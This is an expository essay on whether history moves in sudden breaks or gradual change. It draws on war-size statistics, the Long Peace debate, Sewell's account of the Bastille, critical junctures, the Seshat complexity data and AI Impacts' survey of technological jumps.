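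The evidence supports a limited version of rough equilibrium. After a shock, people tend to return to good locations, and populations tend to grow back to what the land can feed. Incomes and institutions return to their earlier state less reliably. Even where a shock changed them permanently, the lasting change was usually in the level of income rather than its growth rate. Britain and the Netherlands grew by 0.2% a year after the plague, far below modern rates.

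### A few wars make up most of the total

Events can also differ so much in size that a few dominate the record, even though the rules that produce them never change. In the 1940s, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed this pattern in wars. Their sizes have a heavy tail, which often follows a power law.

Under a power law with a tail index of α, the chance that an event is larger than *x* is proportional to x^(−α). With α = 1.5, an event twice as large is about 2.8 times as rare, however large the first one was. Under an exponential distribution, by contrast, very large events quickly become almost impossible. The difference shows in how much of the total the largest 1% of events account for:

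- power law with α = 1.5: 0.01^(1 − 1/1.5) = 0.01^(1/3) = about 22%
- exponential: 0.01 × (1 − ln 0.01) = 0.01 × 5.6 = under 6%

Here the same rule produced all of the events, including the 1% that caused a fifth of all the damage. A historian who saw how much damage that 1% had caused might conclude that those events were of a fundamentally different kind.

War deaths are even more unequal. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) covers 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. His estimate for the largest wars corresponds to a tail index of only about 0.5. With an index below 1, the average death toll never converges on a fixed value as more wars are counted, because eventually one war outweighs all the earlier ones. In reality, the size of the world's population sets a limit. The two world wars account for well over half of the battle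 deaths in Clauset's data.

### The peace since 1945

No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) argues that this "Long Peace" reflects a real change in international politics. Western European states started about two new armed conflicts a year for centuries, but they have fought no wars against each other since 1945. Pinker attributes the change to trade, democracy, international organizations and a growing revulsion against war, and doubts that nuclear weapons are the main cause.

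Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, object that such a peace is too short to show anything. They examined wars over the past two thousand years and found no trend in the time between large ones. If wars that kill tens of millions start at random, once a century on average, about half of all seventy-year periods will have none. When tails are heavy, the average death toll of past wars is also usually too low, because most samples are missing the rare, very large wars. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average is at least three times the recorded one.

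Pinker had already answered an earlier version of this objection from Taleb. He said that in his book he described a past decline without promising that it would continue. He also relies on evidence other than death counts, such as the near disappearance of territorial conquest. This is a fair reply, because a change in rules can affect how states behave before it shows up in the statistics of rare wars. But it means that the case for a change depends more on history and political science than on the length of the peace.

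To test whether the length of the peace is surprising, Clauset simulated many histories in which wars start at a constant average rate and their sizes always come from the same distribution. He then checked how often these histories contain a period as quiet as the one after 1939. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, with more than about 26,600. There were 24 large wars in 181 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003: Korea, Vietnam, Iran–Iraq, the Gulf War and Ethiopia–Eritrea.

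At the average rate for the whole period, we would expect about 8.5 large wars in those 64 years. If wars start independently, five or fewer would occur about 15% of the time, which is not rare enough to rule out chance. Clauset's more elaborate simulations led to the same conclusion, and also showed that the very violent years from 1914 to 1939 were not especially unusual.

He then found that the quiet would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. A rough calculation shows why. Since 1940, large wars have started once every 12.8 years, compared with once every 7.5 years over the whole period. At these rates, it would take until 2111 for the gap to reach about two standard deviations, the usual threshold. By then, there would have been about 13 large wars since 1940 instead of the expected 23.

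This does not show that the rate of large wars stayed the same. If the true rate had halved in 1940, a simple test on the 64 years to 2003 would have detected the drop only about four times in ten. The data are compatible with both Pinker's view and Cirillo and Taleb's, and rule out only a very large drop.

Clauset's test covers all wars between states, but Pinker's main example is war between great powers, where the numbers look more favourable to him. If we count the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the two world wars and Korea, there were seven in the 138 years from 1815 to 1953, or one every 20 years. At that rate, a 73-year gap would have a probability of about 2.5%. But this calculation uses a gap that people noticed because it was long, and it assumes that wars come independently, although four of the seven began within 17 years of each other. Clustering makes long gaps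 more likely, and Europe's great powers had already twice gone about four decades without fighting each other in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Later studies searched for the date of a change instead of assuming 1945. *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård, 2020) used the sizes of all 95 wars, including the smaller ones, and found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely in 1950. *Change Point Analysis of Historical Battle Deaths* (Brennen Fagan and colleagues, 2020) found several changes, including one in the early to mid-nineteenth century, others on either side of the world wars, and another around the end of the Cold War. If the pattern has shifted that often, the most recent shift may not be permanent.

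In *The Decline of War Since 1950*, Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel (2020) measured war deaths as a share of world population and included civil wars. With this approach, they could reject many versions of the claim that nothing had changed. Their measure is the right one for a person's risk of dying in a war, but it is less suitable for deciding whether states have become more peaceful. World population has more than tripled since 1950, so a war that kills the same number of people now counts for less than a third as much.

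The wars of the 2020s have not settled the argument. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program estimated that organized violence killed about 237,000 people in 2022, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, mainly because of the wars in Ukraine and in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Russia's invasion of Ukraine easily passes Clauset's threshold for a large war, but no war between states had passed it in the previous 18 years. Including those years and the invasion, there were six large wars in the 83 years since 1940, compared with the 11 expected at the old rate. Chance alone would give six or fewer about 8% of the time, compared with 15% for Clauset's data, which end in 2003. By this measure, the evidence for a real change was slightly stronger at the end of 2022 than in 2003, despite the invasion.

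## Comparative history of institutions and societies

There are no yearly figures for rules and institutions, so historians and political scientists have argued from individual cases about what it takes to change them. More recently, some researchers have scored whole societies century by century.

### Events that change the rules

Small breaks in routine happen every day, but people nearly always repress them, ignore them or explain them away, so most leave no trace. This is rough equilibrium in the sense of stable rules. The historian William Sewell (1996) gives the example of a bar fight in *Historical events as transformations of structures*. Usually the bouncer throws somebody out and the evening goes on. But if one fighter is black and the other white, the fight could draw in other customers, then the police, and end in a riot that embitters a city's politics for years.

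Sewell reserves the word "event" for the rare chains of happenings that people notice at the time and that lastingly transform structures. In *Logics of History*, Sewell defines a structure as a set of shared ideas together with the resources that support them. The French monarchy, for example, rested on the belief that God had chosen the king and on the king's troops and taxes.

Sewell's main example is the taking of the Bastille. By July 1789 France had two rival authorities, the king and an elected body that had declared itself the National Assembly. On 11 July the king dismissed a popular minister and began to surround Paris with troops. Three days later, Parisians seized more than thirty thousand muskets from the Invalides, a military building, and went on to the Bastille, an old fortress and prison, to get gunpowder. Nearly a hundred of them died in the attack. The attackers freed seven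 prisoners and killed the commander.

The storming of the Bastille in July 1789 had a lasting effect on what people thought a crowd could rightfully do. Crowds had fought soldiers before, and the leading historian of the attack thinks the Invalides mattered more militarily. Before the attack, educated people regarded crowd violence as a kind of natural disaster, and "revolution" meant any great change in the affairs of a state. By the end of the month, "revolution" meant a rising in which the people rightfully use force to impose a new political order.

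That idea took twelve days to form, from 12 to 23 July. The Assembly at first treated the attack as "disastrous news". On the 15th its delegates visited Paris, expecting chaos, and found joyful crowds. By the 17th the king had withdrawn the troops, recalled the minister and come to Paris to accept the city's new government. On the 20th a conservative deputy proposed condemning political violence, and others objected that this would insult the people who had saved them. On the 23rd, after another crowd had murdered two officials, even a conservative who wanted to stop the killing called the events of 14 July "a national insurrection against despotism".

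Self-interest partly explains the Assembly's response. Once the king had backed down, the Assembly had good reason to side with Paris, but much less reason to proclaim a principle that a later crowd could use against it. Sewell attributes the proclamation to the emotion of those days and to the ambiguity of "the people", which could mean either the whole nation or the poor.

Events can also set off other events. Rumours of brigands spread panic through the countryside, and villagers armed themselves. In most places they turned to their lords for leadership, and this briefly strengthened the old order. But the Assembly mistook the panic for a general peasant rising, and on the night of 4 August it abolished the feudal system and most legal privileges.

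If a lasting change in a society's working rules is enough to count as a discontinuity, history has had far more than a handful, including at least two in the summer of 1789 alone. Sewell also describes events as having a "fractal character". The taking of the Bastille consists of smaller events, such as the king's visit to Paris, and belongs to larger ones, such as the French Revolution and the remaking of Europe between 1789 and 1815. This resembles the view that changes come in all sizes, with no gap between the fundamental ones and the rest.

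Sewell's events differ from Hanson's discontinuities in kind, not just in size. Sewell counts something as an event only if the people living through it notice it, but nobody living through the spread of farming, one of Hanson's discontinuities, could have seen that growth was speeding up.

### Critical junctures

Political scientists have a related idea, the critical juncture, a short period in which choices have unusually lasting effects. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, 2007) complains that scholars often use the term for any time of upheaval, and proposes two tests.

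A critical juncture must be short compared with the process it starts. A decade could be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year. The standard for Hanson's eras also measures speed by comparison, but it compares a transition with the growth that came before it.

Powerful people must also have more options than usual, and their decisions must be much more likely to affect the outcome than before or afterwards. Rules about which side of the road to drive on are an example. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where drivers choose freely until chance gives one side a lead and everyone else follows. In Capoccia and Kelemen's account, politicians played a larger part in the actual history. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to much of Europe.

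They suggest a formula for comparing junctures:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. If decisions taken over one month raise the chance of a civil war ten years later from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is 0.33 × 4.8, or about 1.6. If an hour of decisions raises the chance from 0.9 to 0.95 ten hours before the war, the score is 0.05 × 2.3, or about 0.1. Capoccia and Kelemen intend the formula to make historians state what they are claiming. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and they don't expect historians to calculate scores.

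P₀ is the *lowest* probability because a critical juncture need not change anything. Suppose a democracy has a 95% chance of surviving, a crisis cuts this to 30%, and its leaders' decisions bring it back to 95%. The rules are the same at the end, even though the decisions greatly affected its chance of survival. In earlier work, Capoccia compared interwar European democracies that collapsed with others that survived similar crises. A historian who studied only the collapses could easily conclude that any crisis of that kind destroys a democracy.

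Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, where a slow cause passes a threshold. A slow cause makes the outcome steadily more likely, so there is no brief period when decisions matter much more than usual. In Hansen and Prescott's model, for instance, factories become profitable whatever anyone decides that year. On that account, the Industrial Revolution was a discontinuity but not a critical juncture. A critical juncture can also occur without a discontinuity, as when a democracy narrowly survives.

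| | Sewell's event | Critical juncture | Hanson's discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to leave a lasting change | yes | no | yes |
| People have to notice it at the time | yes | no | no |
| Choices have to matter more than usual | no | yes | no |
| How short it must be | no fixed limit | short compared with what follows | less than one doubling of the old economy |

A critical juncture for one institution may leave others unchanged. A crisis can remake a country's political parties without affecting its constitution, so it makes little sense to ask whether a year was a turning point without naming the institution.

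### Braudel's slow structures

The French historian Fernand Braudel led the Annales school, which studied whole societies over long periods. As Sewell recounts, he regarded the history of events as froth on the waves. He thought the history that mattered was that of geography, ecology and habits of mind, which last for centuries, and of slow changes in population and the economy. If these largely determine what people can do, the choices of kings and assemblies matter little, even in a crisis.

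The stable ranking of Japan's regions by population density fits this view, since the ranking depends largely on geography. But the feudal dues that the Assembly abolished in one night had also lasted for centuries, so age alone does not make a rule hard to change.

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins tried to give both structures and events a role in his account of the British captain James Cook's arrival in Hawaii in January 1779. Cook landed during a festival for the god Lono, who was supposed to come by sea and later leave. On Sahlins's reading, Hawaiians took Cook for Lono and welcomed him. Cook left when Lono was due to leave, but a damaged mast forced him to return, which made him look like a threat to the king, and Hawaiians killed him in a fight on the beach. A later king, Kamehameha, adopted Cook as an ancestral spirit, befriended British traders, and acquired enough guns and ships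 to conquer all the islands.

The anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere disputes this account and thinks the Hawaiians treated Cook as a chief while he was alive and as a god only after his death. Sewell sides with Sahlins but doesn't think the dispute matters for the general point. On either account, Hawaiians made sense of the newcomers through ideas they already had, and acting on those ideas changed their society. The ships' arrival was an outside shock, but its effects depended on the rules Hawaiian society already had. The Black Death's effects on serfdom may have depended on existing rules in the same way.

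### Is the dispute only about scale?

In *Business Cycles* (1939), the economist Joseph Schumpeter suggested a way to reconcile sudden and gradual accounts of economic change. His theory required innovations to come in bursts that upset the economy, but economic historians objected that every innovation they studied had grown out of many small steps. Schumpeter answered that both descriptions were right, for different purposes. He compared them to two views of a forest, whose outline looks smooth from far away and jagged from close up, without any contradiction. Economic change follows the opposite pattern, with jumps in the broad view of theory and tiny steps in the historian's close study.

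The summer of 1789 is a good test because its records are full enough to follow events day by day. The new idea of revolution developed in small steps, and no single speech introduced it. The Assembly mourned the violence on 14 July, half excused it on the 16th and defended it on the 20th. But the whole change took only twelve days, after centuries in which Europeans had seen crowd violence as mere disorder. People who call the change gradual and people who call it sudden could therefore agree about everything that happened.

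They could still disagree about whether it would have happened anyway. The French state was nearly bankrupt by 1786, and once the king had summoned representatives to approve new taxes, some form of representative government was practically certain. Slow causes may account for that much, but they don't explain as well the idea that a crowd may act for the nation. After the Bastille fell, the crowd demanded the deaths of the remaining defenders, then spared them when some soldiers asked for mercy. Sewell thinks that a general slaughter might have stopped the Assembly from ever embracing the attack. This is a guess, but it fits Capoccia and Kelemen's advice that historians consider only alternatives that were available at the time and narrowly rejected.

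The time scale also does not determine whether a change lasts. France had a king again in 1814, but the feudal dues did not come back. A lasting rise in the growth rate looks abrupt on a chart of millennia and gradual on a chart of decades, but the line is steeper afterwards on both. Schumpeter's answer therefore settles the argument about how sudden changes are, but not whether they were inevitable or permanent.

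Schumpeter did not think that small steps always add up to a large change. He wrote that nobody could get a railway by adding more and more mail coaches.

### Scoring societies by century

Single cases can't show how often rules change, partly because historians choose cases whose importance they already know. The Seshat databank is an attempt to collect comparable evidence from many societies. According to *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2022), it covers more than 35 regions and more than 370 polities, or independent political units. For each region, researchers list every known polity that held it over periods of up to 10,000 years and code more than 200 features at 100-year intervals.

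The researchers combine many of these features into nine broad characteristics, including a society's size, levels of administration, use of writing and forms of money. These tend to rise together, so a single number can summarize most of the variation between societies. Seshat's measure of social complexity is the weighted sum of the nine that accounts for as much of this variation as possible. It accounts for 77%, with almost equal weight on each characteristic. If the nine were unrelated, the best such sum would account for about a ninth, or 11%.

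The measure depends on interpretation, since experts have to decide such things as how many levels of officials a kingdom had. Where they disagree or have no evidence, the researchers fill in several plausible values and combine the results. The data are also recorded in steps of a century, which is too coarse to show how fast shorter changes happened. For example, the 26 years from the fall of the Bastille to Napoleon's final defeat would take up about a quarter of one step.

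Archaeologists had long disagreed about the pace of cultural change. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, describe some who see gradual change that speeds up over time, and others who see long periods of stasis broken by sudden gains or losses of many traits at once. Most mathematical models, which borrow from genetics, supported the gradual view. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, reviewed the Seshat results and supported the second view, finding "periods of apparent stasis interspersed by rapid change". They consider contact between polities, through war, competition or imitation, the most important source of large changes.

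The word "apparent" is a sensible precaution. If coders have evidence from only one part of a kingdom's history and apply it to the whole, the kingdom will seem unchanged until another replaces it, when every feature may change at once. Slow improvement would then look like long periods of stability broken by sudden jumps.

### A rise lasting 2,500 years

Wand and Hoyer asked whether different regions took about the same time to become complex. They rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1 and found that scores cluster at low and high values, with fewer in between. They used the dip between the clusters as a threshold. For each region, they then reset the calendar so that year 0 was the century in which it first crossed the threshold, which for Latium, the area around Rome, was 500 BC. This let them lay the regions' histories on top of one another and fit one S-shaped curve to all of them:

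score = b + a / (1 + e^(−c(t − d)))

The score rises from near *b* and levels off near *a* + *b*, where *c* sets the steepness of the rise and *d* its midpoint. The rise took about 2,500 years, and the curve's typical error was 0.11.

The length of the rise depends on the chosen start and end points, because an S-curve approaches its lower and upper levels without reaching them. A curve that takes 2,500 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way up takes almost 4,000 years to go from 3% to 97%. Wand and Hoyer also got about 4,000 years when they used looser thresholds. When they measured the regions separately with the stricter thresholds, the average was about 2,200 years, and only two of 22 regions took more than 4,000.

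This gradual curve need not contradict the staircase that Turchin and Gavrilets describe. If each region rises in three or four jumps, and the jumps come at different times, the average of 23 regions will be fairly smooth. The curve also fits the data too loosely to rule out jumps. A curve that takes 2,500 years to go from 10% to 90% of its range rises by at most 4.4 points out of 100 in a century, so the typical error of 11 points equals two and a half centuries of growth at the fastest rate. Part of the agreement between regions also comes from resetting the calendar, which makes them all cross the threshold at the same moment.

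Conquest causes some of the jumps. When an empire annexes a region, the region takes on the empire's score, although its people may live much as before. Wand and Hoyer therefore repeated the analysis using only the unbroken stretch of history in which each region crossed the threshold. They first ended a stretch only at major cultural breaks, such as a new language and ideology or a mass migration. These stretches averaged a little over a thousand years, and the curve was about as steep as before. Ending stretches at any major political change as well left about five centuries per region, too few to show where the upper level lies.

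No region completed its rise under one continuous set of institutions. Wand and Hoyer infer that a society has to change its governing institutions to become highly complex. That may be true, but the figures don't establish it. When institutions last 5 centuries and the rise takes 25 centuries, any region will go through several sets of institutions, whether or not the changes help.

Hindsight also affects the choice of regions. Twelve of the 35, including every region in Oceania and Australia, never crossed the threshold, so Wand and Hoyer had to exclude them. The excluded regions had about six centuries of data on average, compared with 57 for the others. Some might have followed the same curve with more time or better records. The result therefore describes how long the rise took where it happened, and doesn't show that societies generally rise.

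If the curve is roughly right, these regions moved from one settled pattern to another over a period about as long as Hanson's fitted transition to farming. But the rise came well after farming. Wand and Hoyer cite a study that found that the first states, those with no neighbouring state to copy, appeared on average about 3,400 years after people came to rely on farming. The levelling off at the top is also uncertain. A society that already has writing, coins and several ranks of officials may have few points left to gain, so the scoring could explain some of the levelling off, and the data end before industrialization.

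### Measuring how unusual a change was

Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, used Seshat to look for unusual changes without choosing the dates in advance. They followed 25 regions from 3800 BC to AD 1800 using two measures. "Scale" combines population, territory and the size of the largest town. "Computation" covers a society's capacity to handle information through writing, officials, roads and money. Each region's history is a path on a chart of these two measures.

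The first step is to learn what normally happens. For every position on the chart, the researchers estimated the average movement and how much movements vary around it, using all the regions together. A small society with little writing might typically grow a little in a century, but with a wide range of outcomes. In symbols, a change over a short time is

dx = F(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW

where *x* is the society's position, *F* the typical movement, *D* the size of the variation and *dW* random noise.

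Each observed step then gets a score for how unlikely it was. If *p* is the chance of a step at least that far from the typical one, the score is −log₁₀ *p*. A one-in-a-hundred step scores 2 and a one-in-a-thousand step scores 3. Bae and colleagues mark steps that score 2 or more.

The last part of the method uses three consecutive observations to check what happened after an unusual step. The bridge score measures how unusual the second observation is, given the first and third. The endpoint score measures how unusual the third is, given only the first. Together, the scores sort unusual steps into four classes: localized, recovered, persistent and off-path.

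An invented example shows how the classes work. Suppose normal growth varies equally on both measures everywhere on the chart, and a society's scale jumps by four standard deviations more than usual in one century. That should happen about once in 3,000 steps, and it scores 3.5. The class depends on the next century:

| Next century | Bridge score | Endpoint score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally large fall, back to the expected path | 6 | 0 | recovered |
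| Normal growth from the new position | 1.7 | 1.7 | localized |
| Another equally large jump in scale | 0 | 6 | persistent |
| An equally large jump in computation instead | 3.5 | 3.5 | off-path |

Bae and colleagues cap all scores at 6. The names of the classes can mislead, because a society that jumps to a new level and grows normally from there counts as "localized" even though the jump is permanent. It counts as "persistent" only if it keeps moving unusually fast in the same direction, which is what the start of faster growth would look like. A temporary dip or spurt counts as "recovered". The classes have no exact boundaries, and a big enough lasting jump would count as "off-path" because both scores would be high.

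Across the 25 regions, societies typically move towards greater scale and more computation. Small societies vary much more in how they change than large, highly organized ones.

Bae and colleagues look most closely at Latium. Its scale rose unusually fast around 100 BC, as Rome's conquests grew. About a century later, as the Republic gave way to the Empire, computation rose sharply while scale rose less. Both steps are off-path, and together they resemble the last row of the table, where expansion comes first and the means of administering it come later. Another unusual step, around AD 600, is closer to recovered and overlaps with the invasion of Italy by the Germanic Lombards and the political break-up that followed.

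Chance is an unlikely explanation for all three. A one-in-a-hundred step should occur about once in every four histories of this length, roughly 25 centuries. But this assumes that variation follows a bell curve. If changes in societies have a heavy tail, as the sizes of wars do, very large steps will be more common than the scores imply, even when the rules have not changed.

The researchers call these steps "exogenous perturbations", but warn that the term means only that the steps are unusual for the model. The cause may be an invasion, an internal reform, a change in the way the society develops or a fault in the data. A high score also doesn't establish that a step was a critical juncture, and a crisis in which a state nearly collapsed but survived unchanged might not register at all.

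Bae and colleagues also compared the probability of each path with that of its reverse. If history had no direction, a society would be as likely to go from simple to complex as from complex to simple. They had enough data to do this for 12 regions, and in 11 of them the ordinary steps pointed forwards on average. The unusual steps pointed forwards in some regions and backwards in others. In Latium they pointed backwards strongly enough to nearly cancel the ordinary ones. Most of the long-run tendency towards complexity therefore came from ordinary centuries, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a few great leaps produced most of it.

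The method can miss slow departures because it looks only two steps ahead. This is a statistical version of Schumpeter's problem. Suppose a society's scale grows by one standard deviation more than usual in each of ten centuries. No step would stand out, since more than half of all steps are at least that unusual. But after the thousand years, the society would be where fewer than one in a hundred end up.

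The rules of change can also shift without any unusual step. Bae and colleagues applied the method to how often 364 English words appeared in books from 1850 to 2019. These records are dense enough for the model to estimate how typical movement varies with date as well as position. Until around 1980, words associated with reasoning were becoming more common and words associated with emotion less common. Then both trends reversed. The average score for unusual steps barely changed, because the model's estimate of a normal step changed along with the word frequencies.

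Seshat has so few observations that, to fit the model, the researchers had to assume that a society at a given position would tend to develop in the same way in 3800 BC as in AD 1800. The fit therefore can't be used to test whether the rules of development stayed the same over those 5,600 years.

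## Records of sudden jumps in technology

Historians often have more data on technologies than on ancient kingdoms. The height of a building, the speed of a ship and the power of an explosive are single numbers, and historians often know the year each record was broken. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, used such data to find out how often technologies leap ahead, so that it could make a starting estimate of how likely AI is to do the same.

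AI Impacts calls sudden leaps in technology "discontinuities". "Jump" is clearer, because each is a change in a single measure and may not affect a society's growth rate or institutions.

### How the search worked

The project ran from 2015 to 2020. AI Impacts (2019) reports collecting about ninety suggestions. Many came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora or seeking a bounty, and others came from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers examined 37 trends (38 according to the project's main page) and left about fifty suggestions for later.

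AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures each jump by the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that it delivered at once. In its example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. A measure that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once does not count as a jump.

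A jump is "large" if it is worth at least 100 years and "moderate" if it is worth 10 to 100. It is "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new value fell outside any plausible continuation. For example, Columbus crossed the Atlantic faster on his second voyage than on his first, a jump of 1,465 years. AI Impacts attributes the faster crossing to experience and chance, and does not count the jump as robust.

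Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events with large robust jumps and five with moderate robust ones. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too noisy, short or sparse to judge. Grace expected many small errors in the data, but would have been surprised if the list of robust jumps gained or lost more than three. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the ten large ones:

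| Event | Year | Measure | Jump, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
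| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | working temperature | 140 |

### New physics

The effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, from early gunpowder to the Second World War, the best figure rose from about 0.5 to 2. The bombs of 1945 reached about 4,500. The size of this jump depends on how one extends the old trend:

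- in a straight line: 1.5 points per thousand years, so the extra 4,498 points would take about 3 million years
- exponentially: one doubling every 500 years, so the 11.1 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would take about 5,600 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also assumes exponential progress and arrives at about 7,000 years. Its data run from about 800 to 1942, and using that 1,142-year span instead of 1,000 years raises the second estimate to about 6,400. The rest of the difference probably comes from rounding the effectiveness figures. AI Impacts adds that a straight line would still give "over three thousand years", which is true, but the correct figure is a thousand times larger. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump on any of these assumptions, though the estimates differ by a factor of about 500.

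AI Impacts thinks the jump to nuclear weapons happened mainly because atomic nuclei store vastly more energy than chemical bonds do. People often attribute it instead to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material to start. US spending on developing the bomb, about $23 billion in 2018 prices, also helped.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, made a smaller jump. The record temperature rose from about 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists had thought that theory set a limit near 30. In 1987 a ceramic reached 93. The extra 58 degrees took one year but would have taken 141 at the old rate, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists a jump of 140 years. Progress afterwards averaged 5.7 degrees a year, and at that rate the same gain would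 take about ten years.

New physics doesn't usually cause sudden jumps in technology. Grace notes that the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially jumpy, and that the energy of particle accelerators rose fairly smoothly.

### Thresholds on another measure

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber, averaging 106 knots, about four times the speed of the record passenger liner. Liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, and AI Impacts estimates that the flight was equal to 351 years of progress at that earlier rate.

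Aeroplanes themselves had improved more gradually. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Their gains in speed had no effect on the Atlantic record for sixteen years, until an aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, and then all of those gains counted at once. Hansen and Prescott's factories similarly have no effect on output until they become profitable.

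The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so, like a thrown stone, it has to start fast to go far. Grace estimates that crossing the narrowest part of the Atlantic requires a speed of about 7,000 knots, so any missile that could make the trip in the 1950s had to be hundreds of years ahead of aeroplanes in speed. Someone tracking the range of rockets could have predicted this jump.

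### One extravagant ship

The steamship *Great Eastern*, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* attributes this jump to both technical innovation and poor financial decisions. The ship never filled its cargo holds, and after years of losses its owners sold it for laying telegraph cables.

AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend if warship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the growth looked more like a hyperbola that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size, and more than a dozen jumps in the warship series disappear.

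When a hyperbolic trend is close to reaching infinity, nothing can be far ahead of it in years. The trend in ship size was about a dozen years from that point, so a ship of any size could have been at most about a dozen years early. The ship's short lead is therefore weak evidence that it was part of a smooth trend. The trend also did not continue, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

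The estimated lead also depends on which earlier ships are used for comparison. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* used the length of the *Great Eastern*, which at 211 metres was not quite twice that of earlier ships, and found a lead of only about 40 years. Weight rises roughly with the cube of length, so a ship 1.7 times as long is about five times as heavy. If ships had kept the same shape and grown exponentially, length and weight would give the same lead in years. Most of the difference between 400 and 40 years therefore probably comes from comparing the *Great Eastern* with different ships over different periods.

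The apparent size of the break at the Industrial Revolution depends on the assumed earlier trend in the same way.

### What changed afterwards

Some of the largest jumps led to little further progress. Over seven thousand years, the height of the tallest structure rose from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Within about a century, Egyptians had built a pyramid of 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

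A new technology can also make a jump before it is very useful. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests that first versions almost always have little practical value and then improve quickly. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month.

Even nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance on every measure that mattered to armies. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 an additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 prices, while a ton of actual TNT cost about $10,400. The comparison is rough because the second figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements. Nuclear bombs kept improving, and Grace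 (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the power of TNT. Nuclear weapons may also have changed how states behave, which explosive power doesn't measure.

A jump in one measure can therefore occur without changing the rules of a period. World output grew steadily after 1950, with no visible disturbance from the first intercontinental missile or the new superconductors. This fits Hanson's view of ordinary inventions.

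Growth can also speed up without a clear jump in the record. AI Impacts found no robust jump in book production at the invention of the printing press in Europe, because the earlier figures were too uneven. But the number of books had been doubling every 104 years before the press, and soon afterwards it doubled every 43. A search for jumps can miss such a lasting change in growth, which matters more than a jump for deciding whether a new era has begun.

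Jumps and changes in growth often happened together, however. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Some of this link comes from the method, which can count faster steady progress as a jump. If progress becomes fourteen times as fast, as it did for superconductors, the measure is 13 years ahead of its old trend after one year, which counts as a moderate jump. If nobody records the next value for ten years, it is 130 years ahead and counts as a large one.

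### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. This is weak evidence about technology in general, because the researchers were looking for trends with jumps. AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how common such jumps are.

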